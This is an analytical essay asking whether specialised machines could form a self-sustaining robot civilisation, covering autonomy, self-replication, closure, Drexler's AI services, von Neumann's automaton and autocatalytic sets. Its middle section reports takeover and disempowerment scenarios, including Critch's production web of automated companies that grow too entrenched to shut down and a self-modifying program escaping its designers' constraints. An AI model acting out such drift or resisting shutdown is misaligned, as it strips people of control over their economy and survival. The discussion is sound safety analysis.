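# Could specialised machines form a robot civilisation, and what would it take?

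## What would count as a robot civilisation

A robot civilisation is a population of machines that maintains, reproduces, directs and improves itself without human participation. The machines need no art, law or inner experience to meet this definition. Nobody has built one, but the idea is old. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) traces speculation about machines that reproduce back to the late 1600s, and a NASA study group spent the summer of 1980 on the design of a lunar factory that could build more lunar factories.

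People disagree about what kind of machines could form a robot civilisation. Some argue that machines built for single tasks would never form one, however numerous or capable, because none of them can sustain the whole or has goals beyond its task. Critics reply that a group can do things that none of its members can. Judging between these views first requires knowing what the machines would have to do.

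In a hypothetical robot economy, a mine, a steelworks, a chip plant and a robot assembly line all run without staff. Driverless trucks carry ore to the steelworks, steel and chips go to the assembly line, and the finished robots go to work at all four sites. This loop looks complete on a diagram, but that isn't enough to show that the machines form a civilisation.

A production line that makes robots is not a robot civilisation, because it doesn't make the furnaces, the ore trucks or the machines that print circuits on silicon. If the mine floods, someone has to decide whether to pump it dry or dig elsewhere, and whether the next thousand tonnes of steel should go into pumps or robots. A team of engineers keeps the chip designs and reworks the process whenever a supplier stops selling a chemical. The line also depends on customers' orders, and would stop without them even if every machine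 still worked.

### Specialists, generalists and autonomy

Each plant in this picture runs on specialised machines. A specialised machine is one that people have built or trained for one task or a narrow range of tasks; if it can do only one, it is hyper-specialised. A general-purpose robot is one that people can set to many different physical tasks without rebuilding it. The difference is one of degree. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, discusses some cases in the middle. Cotra observes that a self-driving car copes with a far wider range of events than an old factory robot does, but can still only drive. Lee argues that for most jobs a simple robot that does 90% of the work is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid one, provided that a person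 sets the box of parts down next to it.

How much a machine decides for itself is a separate matter from how narrow its task is. A driverless underground train is automated, but van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, do not count it as autonomous, because it follows a fixed sequence with no deviation allowed. On their account, autonomy begins with independent decisions and comes in levels. At the lowest level, a system finds the best strategy for a goal that someone else has set. In reinforcement learning, for example, the developer defines a score, and the program learns by trial and error which behaviour raises it. At the next level, the system also sets its own sub-goals. A robot told to clear a warehouse might first practise gripping plastic bags, because it has worked out that it will need to. At a higher level still, open-ended learning systems are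 told only to learn as much as possible, and they pick new goals for themselves by following signals such as novelty or surprise. None of these systems sets its own final goals, which van Lier and colleagues reserve for human or full autonomy.

Autonomy of action is choosing how to reach a goal that someone else has set, including choosing sub-goals. Autonomy of goals is setting or changing the final goals themselves. An open-ended learner is hard to classify because it finds many goals that nobody foresaw, but does so while carrying out an assignment that people gave it. On a strict reading, it has a very high degree of autonomy of action and no autonomy of goals. Some engineers want this arrangement. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) describe a control program that rewrites much of its own code while it runs. They insist that the part that manages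 its motivations stay off limits, since otherwise the program could escape its designers' constraints.

An open-ended goal is one that can never be completed, such as "learn as much as possible", whereas "build 400 robots" is complete once the robots are built. A person can assign a machine an open-ended goal, so a machine can have one without any autonomy of goals, though the two are easily confused. An instrumental goal is one that a machine pursues because it helps with another goal. For example, a machine might seek energy, spare parts and continued operation because they help with nearly any goal.

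### Copying, alone and together

Self-replication means that a machine or system makes a working copy of itself, which can do the same. Taylor and Dorin define a self-reproducing machine more strictly. It may be a whole manufacturing plant, and it must also collect and process the raw materials, within some defined range of environments.

The stricter wording matters because a machine can seem to copy itself while relying on outside help. Bradley (1980), in *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System*, recalls a NASA adviser who could not see why the agency was so timid about the subject. "A lathe can produce a lathe, properly operated", the adviser said, so why not program one to do it? But the lathe needs an operator, and someone has to supply it with metal. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the NASA study edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), includes the more extreme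 case of a robot that only has to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished twin. The robot does copy itself in a sense, but whoever supplied the twin did nearly all the work.

Requiring a replicator to work without any help would be too strict, because no living thing meets that standard. Taylor and Dorin stress that no system is truly *self*-reproducing, since copying always depends on a suitable environment as well as a suitable structure. A robot civilisation may therefore rely on its surroundings as much as it needs to for ore, water and sunlight, but it may not rely on people.

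No single machine has to be able to copy itself. In collective replication, a set of different machines together makes every machine in the set. Taylor and Dorin suggest this to readers who find a single self-copying machine hard to imagine. Freitas and Gilbreath report a similar proposal from a workshop of the period, whose participants called it the Hive. It would be a colony in the asteroid belt, with some machines specialised in mining and production and others in planning, navigation and repair. The colony would make products such as solar power satellites, telescopes and, if wanted, another Hive.

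Taylor and Dorin sort replicators into three classes. Standard-replicators make faithful copies of themselves. Evo-replicators make copies with heritable variations, so natural selection can act on them and later generations may do things that no designer planned. Maker-replicators manufacture other goods as well as copies of themselves. Those who design maker-replicators mostly regard evolution as a hazard to prevent, since people could lose control of machines that acquire new abilities. Many who work on evo-replicators want those new abilities, and ultimately hope to achieve open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms instead of settling into a fixed state. The classes can overlap. The mathematician John von Neumann, who gave the theory a rigorous basis in the late 1940s, wanted machines that could both manufacture and evolve.

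A robot civilisation would not fit neatly into any single class. It would need power lines and roads, which are not copies of anything in the population, and its designs would have to change as ores ran out or conditions shifted. New designs could come from evolution or from machines that do deliberate engineering.

### Closure

Closure is the degree to which a system makes what it needs to maintain and copy itself. One can measure it by mass, by number of part types or by function, and the three measures may give very different results.

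An imaginary workshop robot weighs 100 kilograms and has fifty types of part. It can make all of them except a processor and an image sensor, which are delivered and together weigh 200 grams. The robot is therefore 99.8% closed by mass and 96% closed by part type. If a working robot needs structure, movement, power, sight and control, this one can provide only the first three, so it is 60% closed by function. If deliveries stop, it can't make any working copies of itself.

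Parts that a replicating system must receive from outside are imported parts, which engineers often call "vitamins". People likewise have to eat vitamin C, as Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, while most other vertebrates make their own. Chips head nearly every list of imports because the equipment needed to make them is so heavy, roughly 35,000 times the weight of the chips by Freitas and Merkle's estimate. A high figure for closure by mass is therefore weak evidence of independence, since making the missing fraction of a percent may require the largest factory in the system.

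Freitas and Gilbreath ask whether a system can make all its parts, make enough of them, and make them fast enough. A population of machines that can make every part it contains could still dwindle if the parts wear out faster than it can replace them.

They also divide closure by what must flow through the system: matter, energy and information. Information closure is the system's ability to command and control every process involved in copying itself. A lunar factory that digs its own ore and generates its own power, but relies on controllers on Earth to direct it, has only partial closure.

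Writers disagree about how much this last item matters. Freitas and Merkle treat American industry as proof that complete closure in matter and energy is possible, because the factories of the United States, taken together, can plainly produce more factories. Some critics object that those factories are full of people, and that without human reproduction the whole system would soon cease to exist. Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine might one day abolish ageing, in which case a fixed population of childless workers could run the economy for ever. They also argue that an economy that makes all of its own structure deserves the name "self-replicating" whether or not humans control it. The first reply still relies on human workers. The second is a reasonable definition of the term, but it allows a system to be fully self-replicating and still need many millions of people to run it. Self-replication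 in this sense therefore cannot be what defines a robot civilisation, and a definition must also address the role of people.

### Four functions and a removal test

To run itself, a population of machines would have to perform four functions:

1. make and repair all its machines from raw inputs;
2. allocate work among them and handle surprises;
3. keep its designs and improve them;
4. have aims that keep it going without human demand.

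The first function is closure applied to upkeep as well as copying. Freitas and Gilbreath's checklist has eleven questions, ten of which concern this function: whether the system can mine its minerals, extract its materials, machine its parts, assemble its subassemblies and then its machines, transport, inspect, store and repair everything, and supply it all with energy. The other question, whether its computers can control every subsystem, belongs to the second function.

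Surprises are hard to automate because they are scattered. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of some task. A person still has to be in Chile to do the other 1%. Covering all the mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces in the world would take a large number of people.

The third function takes more than record-keeping, because the system has lost a design if no person or machine can still carry it out. Lee has another thought experiment here, in which everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of what the staff know, down to which settings keep a given machine from malfunctioning, is not in the textbooks. Cotra answers that AI systems could pick up such knowledge by training on the work itself, or could recover it by experiment.

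The checklist contains nothing that corresponds to the fourth function because the NASA group wanted a factory that would serve people, who would redirect it by remote control as their requirements changed. The factory therefore needed no aims of its own.

To test whether a system performs all four functions, one can ask whether it would carry on, and for how long, if all people stopped taking part. The closest published version of this removal test is in Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks it more likely than not that one will exist within ten years, while Lee's median guess in their debate is fifty years.

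The removal test is looser than Cotra's definition. It does not require growth, and it gives a length of time instead of a yes or no. This helps with unclear cases, such as the period Cotra expects in which people still do odd jobs throughout the system and nobody can tell how replaceable they are. The four automated plants would fail her test outright, but under the removal test they might last until the spare parts ran out or the first flood came. Another measure is how many people a system needs, and of what kind. Cotra and Lee consider an AI population that directs human labourers through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could be enough, while Lee thinks the number would be tens of millions.

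The test applies only to machines already in place, so a robot that could maintain a power station does not count if people still maintain the station. Cotra accepts the same consequence for her own milestone because she expects companies to put such machines to work quickly once they exist. Survival alone is also weak evidence of a robot civilisation. A solar lamp in the desert may shine for years after the last person leaves without making, deciding or improving anything, and the test includes the four functions to exclude such cases.

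The list and the test are working definitions, used here because the literature has no agreed ones, and someone else might well divide the work into three functions or six. Neither depends on whether the work is done by a general-purpose humanoid robot or ten thousand single-purpose devices. Which of these functions can specialised machines supply together?

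## The argument that specialised machines lack aims, and the replies

Specialised machines could in principle divide mining, repair and design among themselves. It is harder to see where they would get aims that keep the whole population going once nobody is asking for its products. One argument holds that they would never get them. It has four premises:

1. Efficiency favours machines made for one job.
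2. A machine made for one job has no aim beyond that job.
3. Joining such machines together adds abilities but not aims.
4. A civilisation needs aims of its own.

If all four premises are true, specialised machines won't form a robot civilisation. The premise about efficiency is meant to explain why future machines would be specialised. Without it, the other three would still rule out a civilisation of specialised machines, but people might build generalists instead.

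This is a reconstruction. The premises come from several writers, and none of them defends the whole argument.

### Who holds which part

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, comes closest to this argument, though his subject is the safety of AI software. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, whereas many earlier writers had pictured a single mind-like agent that makes plans and pursues them. One service might translate text, another might plan routes, and others would develop new services. Together they could eventually do almost any task people want done, even if no single system could do them all.

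Drexler's case for specialisation rests on efficiency. Engineers who optimise a system for one task strip out whatever doesn't help with that task. A racing car, for example, can't carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation program can't plan a vehicle's path, because that ability would use computing power without improving the translation. Drexler says this reasoning holds only if the task is limited in space, time and scope, and if the developers take resource use and side effects into account. He regards these as natural conditions for AI services.

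A translation program also has no aim beyond the translation. It turns one text into another and does nothing to make sure that more text arrives tomorrow. Making the program more intelligent need not change this. Drexler relies here on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If Bostrom is right, a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that it completes in a second. A service does not have to try to improve itself either, because other services can do that.

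The argument about joining services together starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that any agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Drexler gives two reasons why a system made of such agents need not itself behave like one very powerful agent, although many people in AI safety assumed it would. First, the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. A program that never acts meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it can't be inconsistent. Second, there is no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into a utility function for the group. Agents that each do the best they can for themselves may end up with a result they all like less than another they could have had. Some services even have opposed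 tasks, such as proposing a plan and finding fault with it.

All this shows that a set of services need not turn into an agent with aims of its own. The argument needs the stronger claim that it never does, but Drexler's position is only that joining machines adds no aims by default. He accepts that people could combine services to build any agent they liked, including a unified one with general abilities. He also points out that evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors, so problematic agents might emerge from AI services without anyone intending it. In a later review of the report, he wrote that dangerous agents could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably.

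Some people doubt that even very intelligent robots would have aims of this kind. *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (Whitby, 2000) criticises predictions that intelligent machines will rule over people. Kevin Warwick, one of the writers Whitby criticises, treats intelligence as enough to gain power. Whitby replies that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies and never have. He thinks almost everyone who writes on the subject has left out motivation. Dominating humanity would take machines a great deal of effort, and he sees no reason to think they would automatically be motivated to do it, though malevolent people might conceivably program them to.

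Whitby claims only that a robot takeover of humans is not inevitable, and he grants that one is possible in principle. A robot civilisation would not require a takeover, because machines could maintain and copy themselves on an empty continent without ruling anyone. They would still need some reason to keep going, so Whitby's question about why robots would make the effort applies here too.

The premise that a civilisation needs aims of its own is appealing largely because of the view that people are the only source of wants in an economy. On this view, software and robots may do nearly all the work, but a tool is no worse off when switched off, so there is no reason to run it unless people want what it makes. Even a fully automated economy would then depend on human customers. People who hold this view expect that to change only with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take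 to include an internal source of motivation. One of them predicted in 2025 that many successful companies would soon need only one to three people to steer them, and put the odds at about 70% that nobody would work out how to build such a source of motivation within five years.

The 70% is one person's guess about the progress of research. The claim that only people want things until AGI arrives is partly a matter of definition, since on this view an AI system without motives doesn't count as AGI, whatever else it can do. The view also allows for an exception, in which a tool might keep delivering what its users asked for after they are gone. In Philip K. Dick's short story *Autofac* (1955), self-replicating factories overrun the world while delivering an endless supply of consumer goods.

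This exception matters to the argument because an open-ended goal, such as keeping every warehouse full, still applies after the last customer has died. A machine with that goal has no aim beyond its job, as the argument requires, but it still has work to do.

### Whether joining machines can add aims

"Aim" can mean a goal that a machine represents and acts on, as a navigation program represents a destination. It can also mean a direction in which a whole system tends to move, even if no part represents that direction. For example, competition between shops tends to push prices down, although every shopkeeper would rather charge more.

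Samuel Butler gave an early description of a system that achieves something none of its parts could achieve alone. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains an imaginary treatise on machines, which addresses the objection that machines can't reproduce because no steam engine has ever made another by itself. The treatise replies that a complicated machine is really a city or society rather than a single thing, and that different specialised machines make each of its members. It compares machines to red clover, which has a reproductive system even though it needs bumblebees to carry its pollen.

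Butler's reply is about copying, and a defender of the argument could accept it, since joining machines is supposed to add abilities. But his example also bears on aims. The bee visits the clover for nectar and helps it set seed without having that goal. The parallel with machines is imperfect because natural selection adapted bees and clover to each other over a very long time, and nothing similar has adapted a steelworks to a chip plant. Butler's account also has people doing for machines what the bee does for clover, so his society of machines would fail the removal test.

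In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed a thought experiment about two companies with no people involved. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and makes steel. Each sells its product for money, or for the other's product if that is cheap enough. The two companies could trade only with each other until they had filled the universe with steel and mining robots that nobody else wanted.

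Suppose, for illustration, that a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build, sells for 12 tonnes, and digs enough ore to make 30 tonnes before it wears out. Ten robots then yield 300 tonnes, which buys 25 new robots. The robot company uses 250 tonnes to build them and has 50 left. The 25 robots yield 750 tonnes, which buys 62 more, and so on. If a robot dug only enough ore for 8 tonnes, the loop would shrink and stop, because each generation would yield too little steel to replace itself. So whether the loop continues depends on how productive the machines are and on the two trading rules, not on whether any human or machine wants it to continue.

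This is a problem for the argument on either meaning of "aim". If an aim has to be a goal that some machine represents, the loop shows that a system can sustain itself without an aim of its own. If a tendency of the whole system counts as an aim, the loop has one, and it came from joining two companies that each lacked it. Defenders of the argument have to explain what sort of aim a civilisation needs that the loop doesn't have.

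A plausible answer is that a civilisation needs aims that can guide choices. The two companies have no way to decide what to do when the ore runs out, and would keep applying their trading rules until the loop broke. Alexander himself says that the real economy is vastly more complicated than his example, and that he is nowhere near knowing whether an entire self-sustaining economy could form such a loop.

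He also raises the objection that companies would have no reason to start such a loop, because there is no human demand for a closed loop of steel and mining robots. The first companies had to sell to people, because there was nobody else to sell to. Later companies could sell to those companies, and still later ones to them, so every chain of sales ends in some human want. The same is true of investment, since the money in any fund originally came from people.

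A loop might still start by accident. Alexander mentions two bidding programs that together raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. Purposes could also drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly, the mine may end up doing something that no human customer wants. A rich person could also give an automated charity a permanent preference for, say, mathematical research, though the charity's influence on the economy would be no greater than its share of the money.

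The objection gives a good reason to think that few people would set up a closed loop on purpose. It doesn't show that a loop would need people once it was running, because a company can change its customers. A steelworks that began by supplying carmakers might later sell all its steel to makers of mining robots. The removal test depends on who the customers are now. If people disappeared, a battery company that sold to families would lose all its buyers at once, while one that sold to the operators of driverless ore trucks would keep its buyers for as long as they had work.

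Another objection is that a closed loop would collapse like a financial bubble. Its proponents say that whenever part of an economy has come to serve only itself, it has collapsed, and that automating consumption would remove the reason for producing anything. One answer is that an economy doesn't need many ordinary consumers. If the rich kept all the proceeds, companies would make palaces and rockets instead of family cars, and the rich would invest whatever they didn't spend. This answer still relies on human demand, but from fewer customers. A more radical answer is that powerful combinations of money and AI would seek expansion and control as a means to other ends, and that their arms races would supply all the demand growth needs.

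The comparison with bubbles may not fit Alexander's loop. In a typical bubble, people buy something hoping to sell it at a higher price, and prices collapse when the buyers run out. The steel company and the robot company each accept payment in something they use themselves, so neither relies on a later buyer from outside.

The objection works better against the path to a closed loop. While people still own the companies, they expect a return they can spend, and they would probably withdraw their money from a loop that paid them nothing. At least one person who raises the objection accepts that an economy made up entirely of such loops might sustain itself. The doubt is whether small loops would last long enough to merge into a single big one.

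### Competition and drift

Owners would have less reason to withdraw their money if the automated companies also kept them comfortable. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how this might happen. In its first story, technology companies sell software that recommends business decisions, and managers discover that it can do almost all their work. Companies that make little use of it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company develops software that can upgrade the management software. Critch calls the result a production web, a network of companies that needs no input from companies outside it.

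The web sells people many goods at very low prices, and the workers who lose their jobs get generous payments, so regulators struggle to show that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, the web's facilities are too well defended, and too important to everyone's basic needs, to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

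Critch then changes the details. In one variant, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up with the web, whereas in the original story the companies abandon them for digital currencies. The outcome is the same each time, because competition favours faster production no matter who takes which step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going. The comparison shows how a process can survive changes in its members, but not how a group could move towards something that none of its members wants, since the walkers presumably all want to eat.

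Competition is a better example of that, since it can push people out of the economy without any company wanting them out. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps the world "on track" towards faster production and eliminates slower methods, including human labour. He advises against treating the process as an agent. If he is right, competition could do much of what, according to the argument, only aims can do, because it would keep the companies producing and favour improved designs.

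A faster version of the story includes factories that build more factories, owned by automated organisations that began as software for negotiating business deals. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble, then produces five more a day until its resources run out. Critch suggests that such factories are more likely if several organisations compete than if one is in control, because competition selects for faster producers.

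One objection to these stories is that a company could be fully automated and efficient while still serving its shareholders. It would trade with the same partners and compete as well as any other company, so it is unclear why it would start to use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Critch assumes that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which developers tuned for productive business practices during the early boom in management software. So part of the drift from human purposes begins inside the companies, and competition alone might not produce it. The software in Critch's story also plans, negotiates and resolves conflicts among staff, so the story is weak evidence about what single-task machines could do.

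*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose influence over an economy even if no machine seeks power. People can steer the economy deliberately, for example through strikes, boycotts and what they choose to buy. They also influence it because it needs their work and spending. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Most consumers have money to spend because they can do useful work. If AI does that work instead, people lose their wages, and as they spend less, they have less influence over what companies produce.

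Competition would push companies in this direction, because those that insist on close human supervision would lose business to those that don't. Developers can also copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to invest less in skills that machines seem likely to take over, which would make it more certain that machines replace workers.

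People might remain wealthy through investments or government payments, while almost all economic activity goes into building computers and running calculations unrelated to human goals. In the more extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

This partly answers Alexander's objection about how a closed loop would begin. All chains of sales may start by serving people, but the human share of demand could shrink year after year without anyone deciding to set up a loop that excludes them. However, an economy that ignores human wishes could still depend on human repair crews, so people's loss of influence wouldn't by itself produce a robot civilisation.

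Kulveit and colleagues do not expect narrow machines to have this effect. In the past, they write, technology either made people more efficient or automated narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex jobs. Their scenario depends on AI that can compete with people at almost every kind of mental work. This gives the argument about specialised machines some support, because older, separate tools left people in charge of decisions such as which sums to do on a calculator. But a complete enough set of narrow services would also cover almost every kind of mental work, and then the same pressures would apply. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

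### Whether the machines would stay specialised

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, expects that companies would eventually prefer a single general system even if narrow services could cover every task. He is sympathetic to Drexler's prediction that AI services will replace people at most mentally demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman system. But he thinks it is hard to make powerful services safe individually, and hard to combine weak ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

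One difficulty is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts. Ngo's example is the essay he was writing, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. That impression came from reading and conversation, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He doesn't see how a set of services would divide up this kind of understanding, or how a service that understood the ideas would work with another that wrote the essay.

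People also use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. Ngo argues that if many services needed similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to combine them in one system, especially one that could learn new tasks as quickly as people do. Developers could still build that system from modules, but he thinks modules whose roles people have to specify, or even understand, would compete poorly with ones that a system learns without such restrictions.

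Language models have since strengthened Ngo's case. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but he acknowledged in his later review that a single general technology can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He noted that developers still adapt these models to particular tasks, which can make them cheaper and more reliable. But a general model in a narrow role isn't necessarily a specialised machine. It may keep many abilities that the role doesn't require, so we can't infer from its current job that its aims are narrow.

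The evidence from language models concerns software, which is cheap to copy, whereas the extra joints and sensors of a general-purpose robot add to the cost of every one built. Lee's point that a simple robot is often cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid one may therefore hold in factories even if general systems outcompete specialised ones at office work.

Ngo also considers what would happen if services did come first. A system made of many services needs some way to choose among them and combine them for new tasks. He suggests that an overseer doing this would need a broad understanding of the world, and would have to carry out and monitor complex plans over long periods. Its goals would therefore be much harder to limit than a translation program's. If it had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

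Competition would also reduce the role of people. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI system's advice or on the way another carries it out. Ngo expects companies to merge their narrow systems into one that makes decisions, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. He reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. He also guesses that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of limited services, in which case their real disagreement is about whether such an overseer could compete.

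The argument does not account for an overseer, a machine that only allocates work. Some part of a robot civilisation has to do this, and although such a machine is specialised, its one job is to set goals for all the others. Connecting it to them therefore gives the system new goals. These might all be sub-goals of something people originally asked for, in which case the system would have autonomy of action but not autonomy of goals. It could still keep going without people if their request was open-ended.

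Ngo's doubts about dividing up tasks therefore count against the premise that efficiency favours machines made for one job, at least for software. None of these writers shows that a machine made for one job must have an aim beyond it, though, as *Autofac* illustrates, the job may never end. Butler's clover and Ngo's overseer cast doubt on the premise that joining machines adds no aims, which Drexler defends only as a default. Critch and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt the premise that an economy needs aims of its own to keep going, since competition might be enough. Alexander's loop counts against one of these last two premises, and which one depends on what "aim" means. These replies don't refute a more modest version of the argument, which is that specialised machines might keep going in one direction for a long time but couldn't choose a new one unless some machine among them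 had that job.

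## The mathematics of machines that copy one another

Specialised machines can't keep going for long unless something replaces the ones that wear out. A machine that only digs ore can't build another digger, so the replacements have to come from the group. Von Neumann's theory of self-reproduction deals with one version of this problem. Origin-of-life researchers have since worked out when a set of molecules can reproduce as a group even though none of them copies itself, and their condition applies fairly well to machines.

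### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simpler ones. Von Neumann pointed this out in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, as a counterexample to a natural argument that machines can't reproduce. According to that argument, a machine needs a complete plan of the machine it is building, along with the equipment to read the plan and do the work. The builder therefore seems bound to be more complicated than the thing it builds, and a line of machines that build machines should get simpler with every generation.

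He imagined a machine in a reservoir full of floating spare parts, of about a dozen simple kinds, such as girders, switches and devices that weld parts together or cut them apart. Taylor and Dorin quote his warning about choosing the parts. Parts that are too large and capable already do what the theory should explain, while with parts as small as atoms, one gets stuck in physics before reaching any question about organisation.

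The machine has four components:

1. a constructor, A, which builds any machine from a description of it;
2. a copier, B, which duplicates any description;
3. a controller, C, which sets the other two to work in the right order;
4. a description of A, B and C, in a form that works like a punched tape.

When the machine reproduces, the controller first starts the constructor, which reads the description and builds a new A, B and C from the floating parts. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the description, and the duplicate goes into the new machine. Finally, the controller releases the new machine, which can reproduce in the same way because it has everything the original had, including the description.

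The machine uses the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. Similarly, a machinist can build a pump from a drawing, and a photocopier can duplicate the drawing for the next workshop. Without the copying step, the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end.

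Von Neumann preferred to have the machine copy itself from a description, which stays unchanged while it is read, rather than by inspecting itself. Probing a working machine could set parts of it going and change the thing being copied.

Von Neumann avoids circularity in the machine's self-description by fixing the other components before describing them. He calls the first three components together D, so that D = A + B + C. He then writes a description of D, called I(D), and inserts it into D. The result, E = D + I(D), is the machine that reproduces. Adding the description doesn't change D, so the description remains accurate.

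Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, explains what goes wrong if a component is missing. Without the constructor, the machine can't make anything new. Without the copier, it can build a replica, but the replica has no instructions and never does anything. Without the controller, nothing coordinates building with copying.

None of the components can reproduce alone. The constructor only builds, the copier only copies, and the controller makes nothing. This gives a precise form to Butler's idea that machines can reproduce as a society. Von Neumann also designed a version of the scheme on a grid of squares, each in one of a small number of states. A single machine with its description would take up about 200,000 squares, according to Taylor and Dorin, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer for some forty years.

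The scheme supports specialised machines less than it may appear to, because the constructor is about as general as a machine can be. It must be able to build anything that can be described in terms of the available parts. Reproduction doesn't require this. Freitas and Merkle quote a critic who calls such universality "absurdly overkill" for self-replication, since much lesser abilities would be enough. A constructor that could build only A, B and C would do. This raises the question of whether even that job could be divided among machines that each build only one or two things.

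### The threshold of complexity

Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make their equals and even machines more complicated than themselves. A press that stamps out bottle caps is far below this level. He had no exact measure of complexity and admitted that he had no good estimate of the minimum, but he guessed that it would be in the millions of simple parts.

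A machine can build something more complicated than itself because the description supplies the extra complexity. If someone extends the description to cover both D and another machine, F, the constructor will build both. The offspring inherits the longer description, so it will also make F. If a random change then alters the part that describes F, the offspring can still reproduce, but it and all its descendants will make a slightly different product. A change in the part that describes A, B or C is more likely to stop the offspring from reproducing.

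People disagree about what machines above the threshold can do that simpler ones can't. Copying alone can't be the answer, because even a growing crystal, which is very simple, repeats its own structure. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of course notes from Binghamton University, takes the threshold to be the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection. Shirt-Ediss reports a similar reading, in which von Neumann was looking for the simplest machine capable of open-ended evolution. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, a 2008 paper, returns to the question of which machines can have offspring as capable of reproduction as they are. It gives each machine a "generation rank" and proves that this rank falls from parent to offspring in most cases, but that there is a threshold for avoiding the decline.

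Shirt-Ediss observes that engineering today is generally below the threshold. Building a given machine takes a more complicated machine, and building the most complicated ones takes people. This is true of machines taken one at a time, but the threshold applies to whatever does the reproducing, which can be a set of machines. A large enough set could be above the threshold even if every machine in it were as limited as a lathe, which will always be below it on its own.

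### Sets in which nothing copies itself

A catalyst is a molecule that speeds up a reaction without being consumed. In 1971 the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman proposed that a set of molecules could reproduce collectively if its members catalysed one another's formation. Such a set is called collectively autocatalytic. Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel later made the idea precise enough to test.

As Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, sets it out, the definition starts from a "food set", the molecules that the environment supplies. A set of reactions is then autocatalytic if every reaction in it meets two conditions:

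- all its ingredients are food, or molecules that the set's own reactions can make from food;
- at least one of its catalysts is food, or a molecule that those reactions can make from food.

Hordijk calls this a RAF set, short for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated".

In the machine version of the definition, production processes take the place of reactions, and materials and parts take the place of ingredients. The catalysts are the machines that carry out the processes, and the food is ore, sunlight and anything else that arrives from outside. The conditions then require the machines in the set to make, between them, every type of machine in the set from raw inputs, which is collective replication.

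In the smallest interesting case, two products catalyse each other's formation. *Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions* (2016) uses this case as an illustration. The equivalent for machines would be a press that makes only lathes and a lathe that makes only presses, both from metal lying around. Each is hyper-specialised and neither can copy itself, but the pair can multiply as long as the metal lasts.

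Researchers have already applied the definition outside chemistry, for example to human culture in *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (2017). Within chemistry, *Defining Autocatalysis in Chemical Reaction Networks* (2021) argues that the definition doesn't seem realistic for small molecules, because when a small molecule catalyses a reaction, it takes part in further reactions that the definition leaves out. This is less of a problem for machines, because a lathe helps to make a press without becoming part of it. The lathe does wear out, however, and the definition ignores that too.

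Hordijk also gives a procedure for finding such sets. It starts with every process on the list and works out everything that they could make from the food. It then removes any process that lacks an ingredient or a suitable catalyst, and repeats both steps with the shorter list until there is nothing more to remove. Whatever remains is the largest self-supporting set, and if nothing remains, there isn't one.

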